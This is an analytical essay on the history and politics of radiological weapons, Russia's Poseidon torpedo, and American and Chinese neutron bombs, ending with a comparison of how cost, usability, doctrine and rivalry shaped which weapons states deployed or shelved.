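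### A treaty against a weapon nobody had

Diplomats began trying to ban radiological weapons about a decade after the superpowers had abandoned them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly, at Malta's suggestion, asked negotiators in Geneva to consider controls on radiological warfare. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a much broader ban on new kinds of weapons of mass destruction. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the Soviet draft did not define such weapons, and many Western governments complained that nobody could tell what it covered.

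The two superpowers then agreed on something narrower. In July 1979 they presented a proposal for the main elements of a treaty that would have banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons. The proposal is described as "agreed joint" in the record of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. The treaty would not have made its sponsors give up anything they wanted, unlike the 1963 test-ban treaty, which ruled out a giant bomb that some generals still wanted.

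The proposed treaty failed anyway. In *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, Bidgood, Meyer and Potter blame disagreements over its scope and definitions, and the secrecy of the earlier programs. Delegations that had never heard of the American and Soviet tests saw little urgency in banning a weapon that seemed imaginary. Even the United Nations yearbook for 1985 described radiological weapons as "not known to exist at present." Some governments also wanted the treaty to prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities, which, unlike the rest of the treaty, would have had real consequences for armed forces. That dispute sharpened after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in June 1981.

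The General Assembly passed a resolution on radiological weapons every year from 1979 to 1992 and then dropped the subject for three decades. The United States revived it in 2023 with a text that called on states not to use, develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. The text also urged the Geneva body, by then called the Conference on Disarmament, to start negotiating a ban on their use.

The disagreements had hardly changed. The United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons* reports that, in the committee debate, Iran wanted the negotiations to cover development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Latvia, speaking for a group of states, replied that a ban on use alone would avoid the complications of a broader treaty. Iran's amendments lost by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions. Russia objected that the United States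 was using the Assembly to impose a disputed project on the Conference.

On December 4, 2023, the General Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 4, with Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria voting against. States agreed less than this margin implies. India (2024) explained that its support did not commit it to any definition of a radiological weapon or to any view of what a treaty should cover.

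Little has happened since. In 2024 the Conference's working group on the subject met for one day. In 2025 it held six days of informal meetings, which also had to cover two other agenda items. The report of the Conference on Disarmament (2025) mentions "areas of possible convergence" but no negotiations. Radiological weapons were on the agenda again in 2026.

### What would a ban add?

In 2023, Egypt's delegate argued that no state or armed group is known to have used a radiological weapon in a military confrontation, and that the term has no agreed definition. The delegate found it hard to support giving priority to a ban on radiological weapons while the nuclear powers refused to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive. Egypt is itself suspected of having tried to build radiological weapons, but that does not weaken the argument.

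The best argument for a ban is that a loss of interest can be temporary. The superpowers stopped because they had better weapons and because the programs' sponsors had gone, and neither reason would necessarily stop a government in a different position. Bidgood points out that radiological programs can use the same facilities as nuclear and chemical ones, so outsiders may not notice that a state has started again. A treaty is easiest to sign while nobody wants the weapon, and it would already be in place if a state later became interested.

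The shared facilities also make a treaty hard to enforce, since inspectors would struggle to tell a radiological program from other work. Written rules may also count for little in wartime. When Iraq tested its radiological prototypes, it was already using chemical weapons in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which it had joined, so a second prohibition would probably not have stopped it. A ban could still help where officials already doubt a proposed weapon, by giving them one more reason to reject it.

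The UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) also leaves a gap by calling these weapons "distinct and separate" from nuclear weapons, so the ban would not cover a nuclear warhead built to leave as much contamination as possible. Diplomats had anticipated this problem in 1969, when Malta's resolution also recommended looking at nuclear weapons that maximize radioactive effects, but later drafts left that part out. The weapon that most worries Potter and colleagues today is of this kind.

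### Poseidon

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and strike the enemy's coast. Russian officials had shown President Putin the concept several years before he announced the weapon in March 2018. Bidgood says it is "not precisely a radiological weapon," since its warhead would explode, but it reminds her of Soviet radiological weapons.

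Russian commentators often trace the weapon to Andrei Sakharov, who outlined a giant nuclear-powered torpedo about half a century earlier. The two ideas are similar, but Potter and colleagues trace the claim of a direct link to a 2015 Russian newspaper article that offers little evidence for it. Crediting a famous dissident with the idea is also useful to the weapon's defenders.

In late October 2025, shortly after the long Burevestnik flight, Putin announced a successful test of the torpedo. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, quotes him as saying that for the first time a submarine had launched it and its reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time." In that statement he did not say how far the torpedo traveled. A working reactor is progress, but far short of demonstrating that the torpedo can cross an ocean.

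The *Khabarovsk*, the submarine meant to carry Poseidon, is also late. Construction began in 2014, and the navy expected to have the submarine in 2020. The shipyard launched it in November 2025, and it first went to sea on August 17, 2026. Workers have started on a second submarine of the same class. An older submarine, the *Belgorod*, has carried Poseidon on tests in the Arctic.

By late 2026 Poseidon was close to entering service but probably had not yet done so. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported that Putin told sailors on July 26 that Poseidon was in the final stage of preparation and would soon go on combat duty. It also reported that the head of the navy said the fleet already had a vessel to carry it. Izvestia announced in an October 29 headline that the navy had gained a new underwater weapon, but a headline is weaker evidence than a formal order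 accepting Poseidon into service.

### Is contamination the purpose?

Bidgood and her co-authors think Russia designed Poseidon to contaminate. In August 2026, HuffPost Greece reported a more lurid version of this view from Western military analysts, who said one torpedo could make whole coastal regions uninhabitable for decades. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has encouraged such fears. In July 2026, according to the state news site Vesti, he said Moscow should help make living conditions in Britain as hard as possible and that Poseidon was the best tool for this.

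The official Russian description is more conventional. Rossiyskaya Gazeta calls Poseidon a strategic deterrent whose main task is to deliver a powerful warhead to the enemy's coast, and Izvestia says it is meant to destroy large targets there. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the opening exchange of a nuclear war. An expert whom Nilsen's newspaper quoted earlier considered it mainly a psychological weapon.

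These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a large nuclear explosion in shallow water near a city would spread heavy contamination whether or not the designers had tried to increase it. It is unclear if they did, because the warhead's design is secret. Medvedev's remark does not settle the question, since he often makes threats and would have had reason to say the same about an ordinary warhead.

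Contamination also makes more military sense for Poseidon than it did for the radiological weapons of the 1950s. Those weapons offered only contamination, to armies that already had nuclear bombs. Poseidon would add contamination to an explosion, so it does not compete with nuclear weapons in the same way. The Air Staff's worry about stray radioactivity also applies less to a weapon meant for retaliation across an ocean.

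A stronger argument against Poseidon is that Russia's own ballistic missiles can destroy the same coastal cities long before a torpedo could cross an ocean. Like Burevestnik, Poseidon adds something only if American defenses could stop most of those missiles. Russia is still paying for a class of submarines to carry it and a base on the Pacific. Khrushchev never spent money on that scale to deploy his giant bomb, so someone in Moscow probably wants Poseidon for more than making threats.

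## Why were neutron bombs developed and hardly deployed?

NATO's generals had a specific use in mind for the neutron bomb, whereas the backers of radiological weapons never made a convincing case for theirs. The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead for artillery and short-range missiles that would kill more by radiation, and less by blast and heat, than other nuclear warheads. If Soviet tank armies invaded West Germany, NATO could use it to kill the crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. It would also leave little lasting radioactivity, so troops could return within hours.

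The neutron bomb had a target, a means of delivery and an effect that commanders wanted. The dispute was over whether anyone could use it without starting a larger nuclear war and whether any government would agree to host it.

### From Livermore to the Lance missile

*Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015) traces the American research to the mid-1950s, when the outcry over fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test led the laboratories to look for "clean" weapons. Samuel Cohen of RAND, a consultant to Livermore, came up with the neutron bomb in 1958. The United States tested one successfully in 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), but the laboratories could not persuade the Pentagon to pay to replace its existing battlefield warheads.

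The first neutron warheads in service were meant to destroy incoming missiles. The anti-missile system that carried them became operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down.

A change in doctrine increased support for using neutron bombs against tanks. From 1968, NATO planned to meet an invasion with conventional forces and tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons before turning to long-range missiles. West Europeans disliked this plan because the nuclear exchange would take place on their territory. American planners worried that Moscow would not believe NATO's threat to devastate the country it was defending. In 1976 the Pentagon asked for neutron warheads for both the Lance missile, which had a range of 75 miles, and an eight-inch gun, which had a range of just over 20 miles.

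### The argument about the threshold

Supporters and critics agreed that leaders would be more willing to use a neutron bomb than the warheads it replaced. Supporters thought this would make the threat believable and so deter a Soviet invasion. In January 1978, the head of the Dutch defense staff told his minister that tactical nuclear weapons in general could deter only if they were ready for effective military use.

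Critics thought that a commander losing a conventional battle would be tempted to use neutron bombs early. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* summarizes their fear that the weapon's "very controllability" would lower the threshold for nuclear war and invite retaliation. Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, called the weapon "of doubtful utility" and said it could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange.

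The underlying disagreement was over whether a nuclear war could stay limited. If it could, a less destructive warhead would save German lives. But the Soviet army also had tactical nuclear weapons and might not spare German towns when it retaliated. Nobody had fought a limited nuclear war, so neither side could prove its case. Critics of the neutron bomb feared that its user would feel confident of confining the damage, unlike the Air Staff, which had objected to a 1,000-megaton bomb because its user could not confine the damage.

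The best-known accusation, that the bomb killed people and spared property, was weaker. A neutron warhead would still have destroyed buildings, though fewer of them, and NATO wanted to limit the damage because people lived in the affected towns. Biddle reported in *NEUTRON BOMB*, based on interviews with Pentagon officials, that the weapon was not the "clean" device the public imagined.

### Ten months in the headlines

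On June 6, 1977, the *Washington Post* reporter Walter Pincus revealed that money for a "killer warhead" was in the budget of the agency that developed nuclear weapons. Van Dijk (2015), in *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, quotes a White House aide who recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, called to ask, "What the hell is that?"

Yet the government had not hidden the weapon. The *Post* had described the idea in 1959, and Congress had debated it in the early 1960s. When American officials discussed it within NATO in 1976, no ally objected. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, believed that without Pincus's articles the army would have deployed the warheads "and nobody would have noticed." Pincus told van Dijk that he disliked the idea of producing a new nuclear weapon without a public debate.

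American opinion turned against the weapon. In August 1977, 44 percent of those polled wanted to build it and 37 percent did not. In 1978 opposition reached 47 percent. Soviet leaders called the neutron bomb the "perfect capitalist bomb" and proposed a treaty banning it, but refused to limit the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach all of western Europe. Van Dijk thinks the Soviet campaign mattered much less than the mood in the West, where many people had grown tired of the arms race and were ready to listen to its opponents.

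Carter wanted the European governments to promise to accept the weapon before he produced it, but they wanted him to decide on production first. West Germany, the obvious place to deploy it, insisted that at least one other ally take it too. The Netherlands was one of the few candidates, but its defense minister resigned over the weapon on March 3, 1978, and five days later its parliament passed a nonbinding resolution against production. On March 19, 50,000 people demonstrated against the weapon in Amsterdam.

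By then, diplomats had a compromise. The United States would announce production but offer not to deploy the weapon if the Soviet Union gave up deploying the SS-20. If Moscow refused, the alliance would support deployment, and reluctant members could stay silent. Carter rejected the plan just before NATO was to announce it. When he asked the West German foreign minister on April 4, "Would you do it alone?", the minister did not say yes.

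Carter's advisers persuaded him not to cancel the weapon outright. Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, announced on April 7 that he was deferring production and that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. He also ordered new warheads for the Lance and the eight-inch gun that left the neutron option open. Brezhnev offered a joint ban, but Carter declined, pointing out that the Soviet Union had no use for the weapon because nobody was threatening it with huge tank armies.

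Historians disagree about Carter's motives. Van Dijk thinks Carter concluded that he would never get enough political support, and that he had sought the allies' endorsement because he was uneasy about the weapon himself. Viola (2015) disputes the usual explanations, Carter's moral qualms and European resistance, and argues that he thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. The two accounts overlap, because many of the political disadvantages were in Europe.

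### Reagan's stockpile

President Reagan avoided the problem by not asking the allies. In his diary on July 31, he wrote that "we're not deploying them, we're stockpiling a defensive weapon," and noted that Alexander Haig, his Secretary of State, worried about Europe's reaction (Reagan, 1981, *Diary Entry*). Reagan planned no announcement, and if word leaked, officials would point out that Carter's administration had already ordered the key part.

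The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 7* (1981), dated August 6, authorized production of a weapon, kept the stockpile in the United States and barred the military from issuing the weapons to combat units. The weapon's name is censored in the released copy, but Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (2012) thinks the missing words are almost certainly "enhanced radiation." Reagan announced the decision to produce neutron bombs that month, and the West German chancellor and NATO's secretary general endorsed it.

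Carter had considered it illogical to produce the weapon without deploying it, and militarily he had a point. A shell with a range of 20 miles cannot stop tanks in Germany from a depot in the United States, and NATO would have needed it soon after an attack began. The army would presumably have taken neutron shells if they were free, so by the late 1970s the main obstacle was the lack of a place to deploy them, not money. Storing them at home kept the option open and spared the allies a decision about hosting them while they were already struggling to win public support for new American missiles.

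The mission for neutron weapons disappeared with the Soviet threat. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the elimination of all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, saying that a surprise Soviet invasion of western Europe was no longer realistic. In 2003 the United States destroyed its last nuclear artillery shell, an eight-inch round of the type developed as a neutron weapon.

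France also tested a neutron bomb, and dropped the program in 1986. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a CIA report from 2000 suggested that Russia had become interested in low-yield warheads because it no longer had the stronger conventional army and feared fighting on its own soil. NATO had been in the same position in the 1970s. States seem to have a use for these weapons when they expect to lose a conventional war.

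### A poem in the *People's Daily*

In the summer of 1977 the Chinese press covered the neutron bomb controversy without condemning the weapon. On August 13 Moscow demanded to know why Beijing was silent, in a Chinese-language broadcast. On September 21 General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programs, published a poem in the *People's Daily* containing the line "Neutron bombs are not difficult." Moscow concluded that China meant to build one. China's scientists received an order that year to begin research.

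Ray reconstructed the program from Chinese biographies, memoirs, press reports and social media, along with declassified American intelligence. The Chinese accounts need some care because most appeared after 1999, when a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and all stress self-reliance. Ray found no biographies of the program's chief engineers and no reliable estimate of its cost.

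The Chinese scientists were not enthusiastic about the neutron bomb. Huang Zuqia, a leading neutron physicist, argued in 1977 that it was not clean, had limited uses and would fail against specially armored tanks. Others feared that it would delay their most urgent task, developing smaller warheads for long-range missiles. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, had an offer to move to the Academy of Sciences but decided that the leadership would never let him go. The scientists gave way and combined the neutron bomb project with the work on smaller warheads, which saved money and kept their political support.

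Zhang Aiping did have a use in mind for the neutron bomb. In 1980 he told George Keyworth, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, that Chinese forces would retreat to their cities if the Soviet army invaded. Americans liked bowling, he said, and "we need to bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border." The threat was credible, since the Soviet Union had 54 divisions along the border by the early 1980s and China's army had just performed badly in Vietnam.

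China carried out five tests related to the neutron bomb and the smaller warheads between 1982 and 1984. Scientists described the last, on December 19, 1984, as a breakthrough in principles. Then China stopped all nuclear testing for 30 months. It resumed in June 1987 and successfully tested a neutron bomb design on September 29, 1988.

Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed the neutron bomb. American reports on Chinese forces do not mention one in service, and in 1999 the Chinese government said only that it had mastered the design technology. China is secretive, and Ray acknowledges that he cannot prove it never deployed the weapon. Some writers have suggested that China held back because its leaders did not want to give field commanders the power to fire nuclear weapons. Ray finds this explanation insufficient, because mobile nuclear missiles raised the same problem and China deployed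 those anyway, storing the warheads separately.

### Three puzzles

Ray asks why China developed a weapon that contradicted its doctrine. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a neutron bomb is most useful for striking first against a conventional tank attack. China also did not need to spare towns on a frontier where, as one Chinese scientist wrote, a person could drive for hours "and not even spot a bird." Part of the answer is that Chinese strategists expected the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons early, in which case China would be using its neutron bomb in reply. Zhang Aiping also expected to fight near cities.

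Ray is also puzzled that China paid for such a weapon when it was short of money and Deng Xiaoping, its leading politician, was shifting resources to conventional forces. Combining the neutron bomb with the smaller warheads made it cheaper to continue, but does not explain why the leadership ordered the work in the first place. Deng had told nuclear scientists in 1966 that "we also must do" what others had done. It is unclear whether he wanted the weapon himself in 1977 or backed it to win Zhang Aiping's support for spending more on conventional arms.

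The last thing to explain is why almost four years passed between the 1984 breakthrough and the final test. In 1985 Deng predicted 10 to 15 years of peace and cut the army by a million people. That September, Zhang Aiping and two other senior patrons of the program retired under a new policy for aging leaders, unrelated to the neutron bomb. The following year the scientists warned the leadership that a treaty banning nuclear tests might come before they had finished their designs. They used personal connections to get their report directly to Deng, and the Central Committee approved the money.

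### Five drivers and a coalition

Ray tests five possible drivers of the program:

- the strategic environment, meaning the threats China faced
- the weapon's strategic value against those threats
- its normative value, meaning the prestige or condemnation it would bring
- the resources it demanded
- its technical feasibility

He adds coalition politics as an intervening variable, meaning that alliances among leaders, officers and laboratories determined how much weight each driver received. Two officials could agree that a weapon was expensive and the Soviet Union dangerous, and still reach opposite decisions.

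Ray concludes that no single variable explains China's decisions about the neutron bomb. The Soviet threat could explain the research of the late 1970s but not the final test, when China's surroundings were about as peaceful as at any time since 1949. The weapon's usefulness against tanks could also explain the early research, although a few Chinese short-range missiles already covered the likely invasion routes. Prestige helps explain why China started the work, but by 1986, when the leadership paid to finish the weapon, protests in the West had made it an embarrassment. Scarce resources and technical difficulty help explain why the work took eleven years, but not why China persisted.

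Coalition politics fills some of these gaps. The program advanced while Zhang Aiping was rising and stalled when he retired, but it later revived without him, so his support cannot have been indispensable. A framework with six variables can fit almost any single case, and the evidence about who argued what in Beijing is thin. Ray's negative finding, that the Soviet threat alone does not explain the program, is therefore more secure, since that explanation would have to account for 1988.

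### The technology reserve

Liu Huaqiu, a scientist involved in the tests, argued shortly before the last one that China did not need the neutron bomb. In *China and the Neutron Bomb* (1988), written for Stanford University, he argued that the weapon contradicted China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, that it did not suit the country's empty frontier or its budget, and that precise conventional weapons were better value. But in a Chinese journal the same year, he wrote that China should master the technology and keep it as a "technology reserve."

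Ray took the term "technology reserve" from this phrase and uses it for the pattern in which a state masters a weapon to match a rival but puts off deployment. He does not think the pattern fits every Chinese program, since China rushed to finish and deploy its first atomic and hydrogen bombs. He considers whether it might fit missile defense and other newer systems.

The desire to match a rival can keep a weapons project going after its military purpose has gone. By 1988 no one in Beijing expected a Soviet invasion soon, but China still lacked a weapon that the United States, France and the Soviet Union had all tested. A government may also fear that the threat will return. The expected test ban helped to bring about China's test, because a state that stopped at the research stage might never get another chance to check its design. Finishing the neutron bomb also took fewer resources because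 it shared much of its research with warheads that China did want.

Soviet alarm also seems to have made the weapon more attractive to China. Ray concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but Chinese leaders were clearly interested in a weapon that upset Moscow so much, and he therefore advises American officials to react calmly to new Chinese weapons. In 1977 and 1978, Soviet protests encouraged opposition to the neutron bomb in the Netherlands, where voters would have had the weapon on their own soil. The same protests probably encouraged work on it in Beijing, because China's leaders wanted to frighten the Soviets.

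### Does a reserve count as restraint?

China had the neutron bomb but did not deploy it, which meets the definition of technological restraint. No Chinese commander had to decide during a crisis whether to fire one, and no other country had to plan against it. Ray sees this as a precedent for China holding back other weapons if its rivals do the same.

China gave up little, however. Its own experts considered the weapon unnecessary, and its leaders no longer expected the war it was meant for. China also kept what Ray calls a "quick breakout capability," so other governments would have to judge its intentions instead of counting its weapons. Carter gave up more in 1978, because his generals and closest advisers wanted the weapon and the Soviet tanks were still there. But his deferral lasted only three years. Reagan's government then built the weapons and limited only where they were kept.

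Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls China's nuclear restraint in general a myth that obscures the dangers of its growing arsenal. The neutron bomb gives this claim limited support. China did not deploy it, but finished designs from China's wider testing program have been useful later. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds that the current expansion draws on warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing in 1996.

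### The return of low yields

Analysts now mostly discuss Chinese low-yield warheads in general rather than neutron bombs. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon first gave a figure in December 2025, saying China was probably seeking yields below 10 kilotons. The Pentagon names two precise missiles that could carry these warheads, one ground-launched and one bomber-launched. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the Pentagon thinks China wants them to strike back at military targets and to control escalation in a nuclear conflict.

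China may already have a suitable warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says that analysts believe China has a lower-yield warhead from its earlier tests, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon means a new one. Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* concludes that China can make smaller warheads than some had thought. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. FDD's *China’s Covert Test May Signal a Shift in Beijing’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) relays a CNN report that American agencies thought the test was meant to develop new weapons, possibly including low-yield tactical ones.

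China called the accusation groundless. The organization that monitors the test ban detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day but could not determine their cause, and Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a small earthquake. If the accusation is true, China probably wants something its old tests did not provide.

Any new mission would differ from Zhang Aiping's. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, suggests that China might want low-yield warheads to target American bases and forces in Asia. Hui Zhang argues that China has always shaped its nuclear force around its main adversary, which since about 2011 has been the United States. China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that its government has departed from that promise.

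The American argument of 1977 has also returned. In August 2026 the Chinese newspaper Global Times relayed an NBC report that the Pentagon was drafting a strategy that gave tactical nuclear weapons a larger role in a regional war with China or Russia. A senior Pentagon official told NBC that the United States needed "credible nuclear options." Critics replied that such weapons would seem more usable in a conventional war, which would make a nuclear war easier to start.

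## How much did cost, usability, doctrine and rivalry each decide?

The American neutron bomb had a clear military use and ended up in storage, while the hydrogen bomb had no agreed use in 1949 and became the standard warhead on long-range missiles. Any explanation of why states shelve weapons has to fit both cases. In the table, "for" and "against" show whether a factor favored the weapon or counted against it. Some entries are judgments based on incomplete records.

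| Weapon | Stage reached | Cost | Usability | Doctrine | Rivalry | Who decided | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb (US, from 1949) | Regular service | Disputed | Against: fit only for the largest cities | No agreed use | Strongly for: first Soviet atomic test | Truman, over his scientific advisers | Standard on long-range missiles |
| Gnomon and Sundial, 1,000 and 10,000 megatons (US, from 1954) | Design studies | Unknown | Against: effects beyond the enemy's borders | No known request for Sundial | Weak | No recorded decision | Never tested |
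| Bombs of 50 to 100 megatons (US, 1957–64) | Studies and test preparations | Against: existing bombs did nearly as well | Mixed: a bomber could carry the smaller version | For: buried targets | For, especially after 1961 | Eisenhower, then Johnson's administration | Smaller bombs kept the mission |
| 100-megaton bomb (Soviet Union, 1961) | One test at half strength | Unknown | Against: probably no missile could carry it | For, as a threat | For: the US had far more weapons | Khrushchev | Never deployed |
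| Pluto (US, 1957–64) | Full-power engine test | Against: ballistic missiles already in service | Against: danger to allies, nowhere safe to fly it | No formal requirement | Weak: no Soviet missile shield yet | The Pentagon and House appropriators | Russia is testing a similar missile |
| Radiological weapons (US, 1940s to about 1954) | Field tests | Against: competed with nuclear bombs for resources | Against: chemical weapons did the job | No convincing use | Absent: Soviet program unknown | The armed services, by not adopting them | Abandoned |
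| Radiological weapons (Soviet Union, 1947 to about 1958) | Prototype tests | Unclear | Against: same competitors | Unclear | For, while the American program lasted | Unclear; patrons had left | Abandoned |
| Neutron bomb (US, from 1958) | Production and storage at home | Minor obstacle | Mixed: good against tanks, no willing host | For: defense of West Germany | For: Soviet tank armies | Carter deferred it, Reagan built it | Eliminated after the Cold War |
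| Neutron bomb (China, 1977–88) | Successful test | Eased by shared research | Mixed: less needed by 1988 | Against: no first use | For: rivals had tested one | Deng and the Central Committee | Kept in reserve |

### What each factor did

Cost rarely stopped states from building a weapon that had no substitute. Johnson's advisers turned down the 50-megaton bomb as too expensive, but they were comparing it with bombs the Air Force already owned. China had far less money and still finished its neutron bomb. Potter and colleagues cite a theory by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang that treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for one another, so a state's demand for one depends partly on whether it can get another. The theory fits radiological weapons well, and its reasoning also applies to Pluto, which ballistic missiles made unnecessary.

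Usability counted against most of the weapons, including the hydrogen bomb in 1949, so it cannot explain why only the hydrogen bomb went into regular service. It mattered most when the people who would suffer a weapon's side effects could refuse the weapon, as Dutch voters and West German ministers could with the neutron bomb. The Soviet Union tested its 50-megaton bomb without consulting the people downwind.

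Doctrine decided the least of the four. China developed a neutron bomb even though the weapon conflicted with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States built the hydrogen bomb before its officers had agreed how to use it. Doctrine mattered more as a source of reasons to want a weapon, such as destroying command posts inside mountains or stopping tank armies on the West German border. But those reasons could disappear with the threat, as they did for the American neutron bomb after 1991.

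Rivalry mainly influenced whether states started or revived weapons programs. The Soviet Union began its radiological program partly in response to the American one, and the Soviet test of 1961 revived American interest in very large bombs. Rivalry had much less influence on whether a finished weapon went into service. Of the six weapons in the table that states pursued under strong pressure from a rival, only the hydrogen bomb became a regular part of the arsenal.

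### Threats abroad and politics at home

Most theories of why states adopt weapons start from foreign threats. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) called this view, the security model, "dangerously inadequate" and added two others. In his domestic politics model, nuclear weapons serve the interests of politicians and organizations at home. In his norms model, acquiring a weapon or holding back from it symbolizes what kind of state a country is. Sagan was asking why states get nuclear weapons at all, but most of the programs in the table belonged to states that already had them. Foreign threats explain less about those programs, because a country with thousands of warheads can be in great danger and still not need another type.

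Officials responded to the threats they believed they faced. Potter and colleagues quote Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, as saying that new weapons in one country trigger responses in another and that military intelligence is the link between them. The two radiological programs support this, since only the side that knew about its rival's program responded. Two other cases fit the security model poorly. Carter deferred the neutron bomb while Soviet tanks were still facing West Germany, and China finished developing its neutron bomb when it expected years of peace.

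Sagan's domestic politics model does better at explaining why projects lasted so long. In Ray's summary, the model focuses on a coalition of state laboratories, important units of the armed forces, and politicians who want the weapon. Such a coalition kept the nuclear-powered bomber going for fifteen years. But Pluto had the same kinds of supporters in Livermore, the Air Force and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and it was still cancelled. Strategic Air Command did not get the 60-megaton bomb it wanted, even though it was probably the most powerful part of the American military in 1957.

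These defeats make more sense if we see the government as a set of competing interests. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article on how the United States buys weapons, explains purchases by a shifting balance among the companies that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them. It rejects the ideas that strategic need directly determines purchases and that a single military-industrial complex gets whatever it wants. Pluto's supporters in Congress could write reports and threaten deadlines, but the House Appropriations Committee controlled the money. The weakness of this account is that it can explain any outcome once the outcome is known. To be useful beforehand, it has to identify who can refuse a weapon and what would persuade them to refuse it.

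### Did working technology carry weapons forward?

Seven of the nine programs in the table reached a successful test of some kind, but only one of them went into regular service and another into storage. Pluto's working engine even helped to end the project. These outcomes do not fit the belief, held by many people since 1945, that engineers will finish and armies will adopt whatever science makes possible. Teller wrote that year that objectors could only delay the hydrogen bomb by some years.

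Scientists mattered at the beginning. Potter and colleagues describe a school of thought in which new weapons come from scientists who promote them to indifferent or resistant officials. This fits Livermore in the 1950s well but fits China in 1977 poorly, since scientists there argued against the neutron bomb and the leadership overruled them.

Matthew Evangelista's comparison of the two superpowers helps explain the difference. His American pattern depends on an "open window," a moment when outside events make leaders receptive. The Soviet atomic test opened one for the hydrogen bomb within weeks. American radiological weapons never had such a moment, and Pluto arrived after ballistic missiles had closed its window. Khrushchev's bomb followed the Soviet pattern as far as the leader's order, but never reached the next stage, mass production.

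The push for China's neutron bomb came from both above and below. Leaders ordered it after a dispute abroad, as Evangelista would expect in a centralized state, but when the program stalled, its scientists lobbied Deng. Evangelista's comparison is therefore more useful for predicting where a project is vulnerable than whether it will survive. An American project was likely to fail when someone had to sign a requirement or pay for production. A Soviet or Chinese project depended heavily on a patron, although China's neutron bomb program survived the retirement of its own patron, Zhang Aiping.

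Money and organization explain little about these cases. The United States, the richest country in the world, cancelled the most of these weapons and could have paid for several that it rejected. Horowitz argues that armed forces adopt an innovation only if they can afford it and can change the way they work. Potter and colleagues think his theory explains how a weapon spreads between countries better than why the first country adopts it, and most of the weapons in the table were new types.

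### Prestige and the nuclear taboo

Prestige helped start several of these projects, but governments could get most of it by showing they could build the weapon. Khrushchev needed one explosion, and China needed only to show it had mastered the neutron bomb. Potter and colleagues cite Brad Roberts's finding that status drove newly independent countries to buy conventional weapons in the early 1960s but did not explain why states sought chemical or biological ones. A weapon that disgusts other governments brings less status, which may be one reason nobody boasted about radiological weapons.

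Disgust is also part of the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's explanation of why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. She argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed, a shared belief that using them is unacceptable, and Ray reports her view that the American neutron bomb controversy helped to strengthen it. The taboo concerns use, so a state can respect it and still own thousands of warheads. The people most worried about protecting it may therefore object most to a small weapon that a commander would be more willing to fire. The neutron bomb's critics objected to it in this way, while the 9-megaton B-53 remained available for decades without a comparable campaign against it.

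This is a problem for any theory based on missions, because a weapon with a believable use attracts generals but also alarms everyone who fears they will use it. The neutron bomb had the clearest mission of the weapons in the table and provoked the largest public protest. But the taboo does little to explain why Pluto and the American radiological program ended, since the people who decided were mostly comparing weapons and costs.

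Moral objections alone rarely stopped these weapons. Truman overruled most of his scientific advisers, who condemned the hydrogen bomb, and the officials who advised Eisenhower in 1957 denied that a very large bomb raised any special moral question. Both Eisenhower's and Kennedy's officials did worry that other people would condemn such a bomb, and they could weigh that in their decisions. Such condemnation had more influence in Europe, where voters could bring down a minister. It did not stop China from testing its neutron bomb in 1988, when by Ray's account a norm against the weapon already existed.

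### Weapons that went ahead anyway

The shelved projects make governments seem more careful about asking what a weapon is for than they are. In *Weapons without a Cause* (1996), Theo Farrell argues that the US military services manipulate weapons acquisition to serve their own ends rather than national security, and that Congress becomes more influential as it grows concerned about cost. Farrell studied the B-2 stealth bomber, the MX missile, the Navy's A-12 bomber and DIVAD, an Army air-defense gun.

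The Air Force received 21 B-2s after planning for 132, because of both cost and the end of the Cold War. It deployed 50 MX missiles after planning for 200. Secretaries of Defense cancelled the A-12, which was late and over budget, and DIVAD, which had performed badly in tests. None of the four was cut back or cancelled solely because it lacked a clear purpose. If Farrell is right about the services, a weak mission more often leads to a smaller purchase, or makes a program easier to cancel when something else goes wrong, than ends a program by itself.

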